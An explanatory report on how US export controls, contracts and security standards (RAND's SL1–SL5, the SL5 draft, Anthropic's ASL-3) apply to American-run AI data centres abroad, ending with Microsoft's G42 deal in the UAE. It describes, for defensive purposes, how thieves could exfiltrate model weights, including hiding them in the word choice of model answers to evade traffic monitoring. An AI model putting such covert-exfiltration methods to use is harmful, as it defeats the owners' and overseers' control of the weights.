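# Security requirements for American-operated AI data centres abroad

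## How the United States can bind a data centre in another country

An American-operated data centre abroad is one where a company headquartered in the United States runs the computers, whoever owns the land and the building. The sites at issue hold advanced AI chips, which companies use to train large AI models and run them for customers. Some also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's involvement. The US government wants to prevent certain parties from obtaining the chips or the weights, but the host country's police and courts have jurisdiction over the site, and American officials have no general powers there.

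The United States can bind a data centre in another country through its control over the supply of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, can attach obligations to a chip before it ships and keep some control over it afterwards. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Private contracts and agreements between governments fill some of the gaps left by export controls.

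### Three harms and their safeguards

A thief can copy model weights without disrupting the data centre's service, so the developer may never notice. The defences are encryption, strict limits on which people and programs can read the weights, and an outbound data limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The defences a site needs depend on the attacker it expects, and the American research organisation RAND has graded them into security levels on that basis.

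A barred customer can use the computing power without stealing anything. Most such customers are restricted-country companies, meaning those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, above all China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the practice grew because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours met the demand. Renting computing power over a network is called remote access. Locks and encryption do not stop a customer whom the operator has let in. The relevant safeguard is know-your-customer checks, which establish who the customer is, who owns it, and what it does with the computing power.

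Removing the chips is ordinary smuggling, and most of the remedies are physical, such as serial-number counts, site visits and technical checks on a chip's location. Paperwork helps a little, because chips ordered for a building that cannot run them are probably going somewhere else. In May 2025 BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a data centre could not affirm that it had the power, cooling and floor space for the chips it was ordering, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

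US export law has detailed rules on chips and who may use them, but its control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security created one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, and deleted the entry in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A duty to protect weights at a foreign site now has to come mainly from licence terms or a contract.

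### How BIS measures chips and sorts countries

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP): the operations it performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

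Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 performs about half as many operations per second in 16-bit mode as in 8-bit mode, so its TPP is the same in both. For a group of chips, BIS adds the ratings to get an aggregate TPP. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, which exceeds the 12 million threshold BIS set in November 2026 for computing power sold to restricted-country companies.

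The EAR also sort countries into groups. Countries in Group A:5, which include Australia, Germany and Japan, receive the most favourable treatment on licence exceptions that the EAR offer (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026). Group D:4 lists countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Membership changes with foreign policy. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, after the White House had lifted the arms embargo, and in July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from D:4 to A:5.

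A shipment of AI chips to a country in group D:4 or D:5 generally needs a licence, unless the country is also in A:5 or the smaller group A:6. A shipment to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau needs one wherever the company's building is, so sending chips to a Chinese firm's data centre in Portugal requires a licence. Although the UAE is in A:5, BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips there unless the recipient and every end user are UAE government agencies or companies that BIS has approved, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out.

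### Jurisdiction that follows the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, covers all items of US origin "wherever located", foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain foreign-made "direct products" of American technology. The last category matters a great deal here because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Whether a chip covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use.

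The EAR still apply to chips after they are delivered. They cover export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, a change of use can also count as a transfer. If a data centre begins to sell restricted-country companies computing power above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence, even if the chips stay where they are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies whether or not the company that holds the chips took part in the original sale.

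General Prohibition 10 also applies to companies that would not think of themselves as exporters. It forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance, transport or service an item under the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. "Knowledge" includes reason to know and awareness of a high probability. Morgan Lewis cites a July 2025 BIS settlement in which an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty on the basis of this broad definition.

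The duty therefore falls on everyone who handles the chip. The supplier first checks its customer, and BIS investigates afterwards. According to an advisory on Mondaq (2026), the maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $500 million chip order, the maximum would be $1 billion. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A data-centre company may be more afraid of losing its export privileges or being put on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties that suppliers may not serve without a licence, because either could cut off its supply of new chips.

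### Licences and general authorisations

An individual licence lets BIS set terms for one transaction. The supplier submits a purchase order with its application and states the aggregate TPP of the goods. If BIS approves, it generally limits the quantity to what the order specifies, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS can add conditions that bind those who use the licence, and it usually keeps these conditions confidential. Microsoft's licences for the UAE are individual licences.

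A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, gives some idea of what licence conditions look like. Among other things, it requires the recipient to run "rigorous" customer checks to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. Conditions can also go beyond the general rules, which is their main value for model weights. BIS relies heavily on the operator's own records and reports to check compliance. Companies involved in a breach can face penalties under the EAR, and BIS can also reject the next application.

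Under a general authorisation, BIS vets a company once, and suppliers can then send it listed items without a separate licence for each shipment. The validated end-user programme for data centres worked this way until BIS abolished it in November 2026. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) noted that the programme came with baseline security obligations. The UAE list of July 2026 is a current example of a general authorisation. To join it, a commercial company asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and BIS weighs the company's compliance capabilities and track record along with US security and foreign policy interests. Approval does not lift the separate bans on particular users and uses.

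A general authorisation is faster for everyone, but BIS loses a regular chance to review the operator. With individual licences, an operator that wants more chips has to apply again, and BIS can look at how it handled the last batch. Under a general authorisation, BIS has to find problems by other means. The specific sanction is to withdraw the approval, which is a drastic step against a company with billions of dollars of equipment in the country, and BIS might hesitate to take it over a minor breach.

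### Agreements between governments, and contracts

An agreement with the host government binds the two states but does not by itself bind any company. The United States and the UAE made one on technology cooperation in May 2025. Its practical value depends on how the host uses its own customs service and export laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to monitor the trade in sensitive American goods. If a host fails to act, the remedies are political and commercial. In its November 2026 rule, BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and new chip licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export control system.

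Contracts between the AI developer, the cloud company that runs the servers and the landlord can cover all the harms, including the copying of weights, in whatever detail the parties will accept. The parties check one another, through audits if the contract provides for them, and the penalty for a breach is damages or termination. BIS cannot sue on these contracts because it is not a party to them, but its rules affect their terms. For instance, a supplier must now warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorisation (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

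Morgan Lewis warns data centres not to take "false comfort" from boilerplate clauses and self-certifications, because recent enforcement cases show that standard language does not outweigh other signs of a violation.

### One site, three companies

Suppose a local property firm owns a building near a port in the Gulf. An American cloud company rents the building, imports 2,000 H100s and runs the servers. An AI developer puts its model on those servers and sells access to it. The site has an aggregate TPP of about 31.7 million. All three companies might call it their data centre.

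| Duty | Party | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the licence for the shipment, or confirm that an authorisation applies | Chip supplier, with facts from the cloud company | EAR |
| Control entry to the building and keep visitor logs | Property firm | Lease |
| Account for every chip and obtain any authorisation needed before moving or selling one | Cloud company | EAR and licence conditions |
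| Check who rents computing power | Cloud company | EAR and licence conditions |
| Check who stands behind the buyers of model access | Developer, which reports to the cloud company | Contract, so that the cloud company can meet its own duty |
| Secure the systems that hold the weights | Cloud company | Contract, and licence conditions if BIS has set them |
| Decide which staff and programs may read the weights | Developer | Its own security policy and the contract |
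| Refuse to store, use or service chips known to be there unlawfully | All of them | General Prohibition 10 |

Most of the legal burden falls on the cloud company, as the operator. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and makes no exception for sites that American companies run. The property firm carries less of the burden, but the advisory on Mondaq warns that companies that only house other people's servers may face liability for restricted chips or barred users in their buildings.

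If the property firm buys the servers and pays the American company to manage them, the recipient of the chips is a local firm. In the UAE, approval for the American company would then not be enough, because the exemption requires the recipient and all the end users to have approval. If the cloud company instead keeps ownership but hires a local contractor to administer the machines, the export paperwork may not change, but the contractor's employees may become the people best placed to copy the weights. "American-operated" describes who runs the computing, so a security review also has to establish who owns the chips and who holds the administrator passwords.

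### Where American power stops

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that compliance with the EAR "does not relieve any obligations imposed under foreign laws". A host country's court may order an operator to hand over data, or its privacy law may forbid the operator to tell BIS who its customers are, and the operator then has to choose which government to disobey. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, customers in China may also be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests that the parties promise each other accurate information instead.

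Local guards and technicians are also subject to the host country's law, and its security services can pressure them in ways that no American employer can prevent. The US government can require the employer to reserve certain jobs for vetted people, and releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee can itself count as an export. But background checks on local staff still depend largely on records that the host government holds.

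Under general international law, one state's officers may not search premises in another state without that state's consent, so the BIS officer in the UAE depends on the Emirati authorities' cooperation for any visit the operator does not welcome. BIS has partly worked around this by shifting the burden of proof. According to WilmerHale, under the November 2026 rule BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers. BIS can therefore stop the next shipment without inspecting the data centre, but the rule does much less to control chips that are already there.

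It is also uncertain how far BIS's authority extends under American law. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the seller ships nothing to the user. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to remote access but has not become law. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the November rule. If a court ruled that it does not, the controls on shipping and smuggling chips would remain, but much of the legal barrier to renting them out would be gone.

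## What protecting model weights requires: RAND's five security levels and the developers' own standards

The US export rules no longer have an entry for model weights, so a developer that puts a model on servers abroad mostly has to decide for itself, or with its cloud company, how well to protect it. The usual yardstick is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and an operator has to follow them only if a contract, a licence condition or another binding rule adopts them.

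Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and needs only its architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Weights are easier to defend than most secrets because they are very large and few people need to read them directly. The know-how behind a model is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal it, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. A developer can send weights abroad while keeping its researchers and their code at home, which is probably sensible.

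### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people: security specialists from government and industry, staff of frontier AI companies, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND sorted cyber operations into five classes by skill and resources, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It then listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as stealing passwords and exploiting known flaws in old software. Others rely on bribery, bugged equipment or the radio signals that computers give off. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover, and RAND's sources include a 2007 news report of masked thieves storming a Chicago data centre.

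The experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. If an attack scored above 1 for a class, the security level meant to stop that class had to include a defence against that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that has planned only for criminals could easily have no defence against those eight.

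These judgments are pooled expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 is therefore best read as a goal and a list of measures that informed people think would probably meet it. RAND also suspects its scores understate the threat, because most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone notices.

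| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Main measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Guarded cloud data centres, access logs, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, searches for stray copies, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central stores, no direct reading of weights even by authorised staff, two-person approval of sensitive code, two independent security layers |
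| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate servers, a hardware limit on outbound data, encryption of data in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or purpose-built tamperproof devices, nobody alone with the system, eight layers |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Higher levels require more independent layers of defence because stronger attackers have more zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about). A layer counts as independent if it would hold even after an attacker had completely broken all the others. An operator also cannot reach a level by offsetting weakness in one area with strength in another, since excellent software security does not stop an intruder from entering through an unguarded door.

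The scale covers only theft, so the operator of an SL5 site could still sell computing power to a barred customer. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to secure for organisations based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. The warning is about where a developer is based, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a data centre abroad, where local services can, for example, order a landlord to open the door. Measures that meet SL4 in Virginia may therefore fall short of it in another country.

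Some ordinary leasing arrangements already fail at SL3, which requires the organisation itself or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to provide physical security. At the Gulf site in the earlier example, where the property firm controls entry, the cloud company would have to bring in its own guards. SL3 also bars machines that hold weights from running other companies' work. At SL4 the hardware needs at least its own room, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation it has in mind, though a more customised service might.

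### Turning the upper levels into a standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The most detailed attempt to change that comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. Its co-lead, Lisa Thiergart, said in a talk that the group aimed to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They now aim to provide that option in 2028 or 2029, and want a laboratory to be able to switch the protections on within six months of deciding to.

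The draft says a defender should expect an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To counter this, it proposes a network with no outside connections. Smaller isolated zones within the network, called "weight enclaves", would hold the weights and run only approved, digitally signed code. The rooms would follow the US government's construction rules for places that handle its most sensitive intelligence, with no windows where possible, no wireless devices, and shielding against stray radio signals.

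Thiergart and colleagues wrote mainly for a laboratory that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. A network without outside connections cannot serve the public, so their draft is a poor fit for a foreign site that exists to sell model access. RAND's SL5 benchmark offers an alternative for public services, a sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no function for exporting them. Banks and certificate authorities already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, for their most valuable keys. In 2024 RAND knew of no version for AI models, and it left open many questions about how one would work at scale.

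The US government has started on its own guidance. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop that included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the institute has also issued a draft publication, SP 800-239, with a threat analysis and basic recommendations for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5, the highest level. These are all drafts or proposals, and none binds operators.

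It is hard to say which security level each developer meets now, and RAND did not grade individual companies. Many of its experts thought that developers and other firms already had many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Anthropic's published security goal of May 2025 focused on attackers outside government, which suggests a level around SL3. Probably no developer has reached SL5, since the SL5 Task Force is still working to make that level possible by the end of the decade.

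### How long a copy takes

An attacker who reaches the weights still has to move them, and the time this takes is their size divided by the speed of the connection. Take a model of 1 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at 8 bits each. It comes to 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

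At 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. Hardware can enforce a limit on outbound data, so that even an undetected thief needs days or years to copy the weights and the security team has time to find the intrusion.

Any limit on outgoing data must still let a commercial site send customers their answers. Suppose the site produces 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at 4 bytes each. The operator then has to allow at least 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, a second. At that rate, a thief could copy out the whole 1-terabyte model in 250,000 seconds, just under 3 days.

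A thief may not need the whole model. RAND points out that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per parameter, which halves the times:

| Outbound rate | Full 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 32 megabits a second | 2.9 days | 1.4 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 12.7 kilobits a second | 20 years | 10 years |

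The last row shows RAND's suggestion for SL4, that outbound data should total no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights in a year. For this model the limit is 50 gigabytes a year, enough for about 400 tokens a second. The commercial site in the example sends 2,500 times as much, about 126 terabytes of answers a year, equal in size to 126 copies of the model.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their hard cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it is not. A busy commercial site clearly produces too much output to meet that condition. A strict cap suits a research or training site much better, because little needs to leave.

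Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the draft suggests that operators reduce the output by removing this text before anything leaves the enclave. If reasoning made up four-fifths of the tokens in the example, the limit could fall to 6.4 megabits a second and a full copy would take about two weeks, still far short of RAND's 20 years.

The figures above assume that the thief uses the entire connection, which customers would notice immediately. A more careful thief would hide the weights in ordinary traffic, for instance by encoding them in the choice of words in answers. At 1 per cent of the 32-megabit connection, the full copy would take about 289 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes making this harder by checking whether the model would really have produced the answers that leave a site. The paper aims to slow covert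 copying from minutes or hours to days or years, and presents this as a route from SL3 to SL4. For commercial sites the approach looks more promising than a cap alone, because it limits what a thief can hide without limiting how much customers receive.

Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outbound data were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to business. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of sites in mind.

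A limit also covers only the connections it is applied to, so it does not stop someone from walking out with a drive or plugging in a second cable. This is a weakness at a foreign site, where local contractors may do the cabling and the developer may have nobody in the building to inspect it. Traffic monitoring is the natural backup, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that techniques that work in ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the data volumes of an AI site.

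### Copies, approvals and people

Every copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. An operator must track the copies at SL2 and keep them in a few central stores at SL3. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy, and that each new copy should need several approvals, including a senior executive's. These controls fail when someone forgets a backup or a test server. Limiting copies also conflicts with the purpose of a foreign site, because a data centre in the Gulf can serve customers with a model only if it holds the weights. Every such site therefore adds a copy, and probably another with each new version of the model.

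Delivering the copy can also be awkward. The SL5 draft bars weight enclaves in different buildings from connecting directly over a network, and it requires any transfer above the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier can carry the drives within one country, but delivery to a foreign site means taking them through an airport and past customs officers who may want to inspect them. The encryption should make a seized drive useless if the key travels separately. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

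Developers can give researchers useful access without letting them read the weights. One of RAND's options at SL3 is to let approved staff run any code on a server whose output is tightly limited, for example to 1 gigabyte per person per month. The number of accounts matters as much as the quota, and RAND suggests 50 as a possible ceiling. If 50 people used their full allowance to steal, they could together remove a 4-bit copy of the 1-terabyte model in 10 months. That would take a large conspiracy, but an attacker might also do it by hijacking accounts.

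Two-person approval means no one can change sensitive code or copy weights alone. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key, so that neither half works without the other. Two-person approval fails if the two people collude, if an attacker controls both their computers, or if the software has an emergency override. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before certain code changes take effect, so that an attacker with several hijacked accounts cannot propose, approve and apply a change overnight.

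Two local approvers at a foreign site may not be very independent of each other, because the same security service can put pressure on both. Requiring one of them to be in the United States works for software but not for the server room, where the SL5 draft would require two fully vetted people to be present at all times and one of them to escort every visitor, including repair technicians. Small foreign sites might struggle to find enough such people for every shift.

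Vetting is meant to identify people whom an attacker could bribe, blackmail or plant. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and candidates complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. At the upper levels, interviewers also speak to candidates and their references. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that a company may need government help to vet people adequately. A government can draw on intelligence files and criminal records that companies don't have access to.

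Even that help may be of limited use with local staff abroad, because the host government holds most of their records. The host's employment and privacy laws may also limit how closely an employer can monitor them. Sending Americans instead solves the records problem, but they too are subject to local law and can be threatened.

Colleagues often notice warning signs before the employer does. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had seen worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. Making it easy to report concerns is therefore a cheap measure at any site, though it will work less well where staff suspect that their own government is behind what they have seen.

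### Encrypting weights while the chips use them

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in a cable. To run the model, though, a chip has to work on the decrypted numbers, and someone who controls the server can then try to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip keeps a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the server cannot read. Roughly, it works like this:

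1. The chip creates an encryption key inside the protected area and never releases it.
2. The chip sends the developer an attestation, a signed report of which chip it is and what software it is running. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. If the report matches what the developer expects, the developer sends the weights in a form that only the protected area can decrypt.
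4. Approved code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer.

RAND's experts agreed on confidential computing more than on almost any other measure, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. It is especially attractive for a foreign site because the developer can check the machine from the United States before sending anything, and the local administrators never need access to the weights. In the earlier example of a cloud company with a local contractor running its servers, it would protect the weights from the contractor's employees, at least if they attacked only through software.

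Current chips do not offer the full protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw there can also undermine the AI chip's security. Today's systems also do not stop an attacker from leaking the weights by combining several operations that are harmless on their own and individually approved. One workaround is to allow only large, pre-checked blocks of code, which makes the engineering harder. The security guarantees for commercial chips exclude physical attacks, in which someone opens the machine and taps the circuits.

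That last exclusion is serious abroad, because a host government with access to the building has the time and opportunity to attach a probe to a chip, which a remote hacker cannot do. The safeguard that most reduces a developer's dependence on local staff therefore has its main gap in physical attacks, which the host state is best placed to carry out. Better chips would help, but manufacturers have to build in such protections before they finalise a design, and Thiergart and colleagues expect the work to take years.

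The encryption also protects the weights only if the approved code is safe. If someone on the developer's staff signs a program that sends out the weights, the protected area will run it, so these systems still need two-person approval and limits on outbound data.

### Tampering and the origin of the hardware

Tamper detection is the usual defence against physical attack. A sealed enclosure or sensor detects that someone has opened or drilled into a machine, and the machine can then erase its keys and the weights in its memory. The SL5 draft calls for this protection around every component that holds decrypted data, including the processor cores, but leaves the choice of mechanism to the operator. False alarms are the main drawback, since each one takes a working server out of service. A skilled attacker may also be able to bypass the sensor.

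Regular inspection backs up the sensors. At SL3, RAND suggests a careful sweep for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL5, trusted staff should check the isolated machines about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Swapped cables are a real threat, as RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that gives full remote control of a device.

The developer needs someone it trusts in the building to do this, which is harder to arrange abroad. Automatic erasure also matters more there. If local forces seize a running site, or a missile or drone attack makes the staff evacuate, the operator may have no working connection to send an erase command over.

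An attacker can also tamper with the hardware before it arrives. A hidden change made at the factory could bypass every safeguard described so far, including attestation, because the chip would report that nothing was wrong. The SL5 draft therefore asks buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, confirm that memory isolation and code checks work, and examine critical parts with methods such as X-rays. Sampling can miss a few altered chips in a large shipment. The draft also notes that private companies normally have no access to the US government's trusted-supplier programme for chips.

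Operators of new AI data centres often settle for processors with weaker isolation because better ones are scarce, according to a Lava Labs analysis reported by SecurityWeek. Shipping the equipment abroad adds warehouses, freight companies and customs checks where someone could open a crate. When a part breaks, the operator may be tempted to buy a replacement locally instead of waiting for one from a vetted supplier.

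At SL3, RAND extends the concern to everything in the building, including the air conditioners. It cites a report on how the attack on the American retailer Target showed the danger of cooling systems that outsiders can reach over a network. At a leased site, the landlord often chooses and maintains the cooling equipment. An American operator can, and probably should, keep those systems on a separate network, but it will know less about who made and services them than it does for its own servers.

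### What developers have promised

AI companies have policies that tie security to how dangerous a model could be. In 2024, RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples, and found that such policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. It published its five security levels partly to fill that gap.

Anthropic has since published more detail. Its policy sets out AI Safety Levels, each with a security standard, and defines the capability thresholds at which the company moves up a level (Anthropic). In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed primarily at sophisticated attackers outside government. Two people must authorise access to model weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits outbound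 data from the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits "preliminary", which is reasonable given how much output a commercial model produces.

The policy in force at the time said the standard should stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded targeted state operations with new techniques, insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people with standing or temporary access to the systems that process the weights.

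ASL-3 therefore looks similar to RAND's SL3 but is narrower on insiders, whom RAND treats as a central threat at that level. This difference is important at a foreign site because the host government would most want to recruit people with access to the running systems, and a developer could meet its own ASL-3 standard without claiming to be safe from them.

The policy covered cloud partners, at least on paper. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard when they ran in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The provision depended on who ran the environment, so it would cover an American cloud company's sites in both Abu Dhabi and Ohio. It is less clear how the policy treated a cloud company's own technicians, who can touch the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. They could count as insiders, as part of the supply chain, or as another company's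 employees who might be spying.

Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy. Such commitments have a basic weakness, because the company that makes them can also rewrite them. A duty in a contract or licence condition is harder to change because the other party has to agree.

Security leaders at other developers have helped write stricter standards without committing their companies to them. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic staff. Thiergart and colleagues state that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document.

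Anthropic's ASL-3 policy left the company to evaluate whether its own measures were good enough. RAND calls for outside testers from SL2 upwards and, at SL3, an elite external team with employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider. But RAND does not consider government accreditation necessary even at SL5, and the SL5 draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit a facility. A cloud company or government that does not want to rely on the developer's own assessment would have to negotiate a right to inspect.

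## Microsoft's licences in the United Arab Emirates, 2024 and 2025

Microsoft negotiated a right of inspection of this kind in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and runs data centres. Over the next 18 months, the US government granted Microsoft individual licences to send advanced AI chips to its own data centres in the UAE. The licences do not appear to be public, so outsiders have to piece together their conditions from Microsoft's brief descriptions and three unnamed people who spoke to the news site Axios.

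### From a call for sanctions to an investment

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Washington was worried about the company's history with China. G42 had taken a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used equipment from the blacklisted telecoms company Huawei, and had ties to a Chinese genetics firm with blacklisted subsidiaries, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) summarises his case. G42 "categorically" denied connections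 to the Chinese government or its military industry, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024).

Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that G42 had already reached an understanding with BIS in 2023 to reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. In February 2024 G42 said that it had sold its Chinese investments. But according to Bloomberg's *GOP lawmakers call for intelligence probe of Microsoft G42 deal* (2024), a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle called Lunate was taking over the fund that had held stakes in units of Chinese technology companies. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and Lunate, so the stakes remained within his business empire.

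Microsoft (2024) announced on 15 April that it was taking a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its main systems to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The Biden administration had largely arranged the deal, according to The New York Times, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements for this and other partnerships. Fortune (2024) reported that in June the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei.

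### The assurance agreement

The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Both governments were closely consulted on the text, and the agreement requires each company to give security assurances to its home government. But Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* found in May 2024 that no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE governed the transfer of sensitive technology.

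The New York Times reported that G42 had to stop using Huawei telecoms equipment, seek permission before sharing its technologies with other governments or militaries, and refrain from using the technology for surveillance. Microsoft gained the power to audit how G42 used the technology. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would also check who its customers were and would not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. The contract requires these customer checks, but nobody has reported the wording of this requirement or how far up a chain of shell companies G42 has to look.

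In a later statement on its UAE investments, Microsoft (2025) described the agreement more broadly, as covering cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer practices. Microsoft says the agreement "ensures" that both companies meet or exceed US standards in these areas, and that they have built "a strong compliance infrastructure" based on industry practice and auditing standards. Microsoft does not name the standards or give any audit results in the statement.

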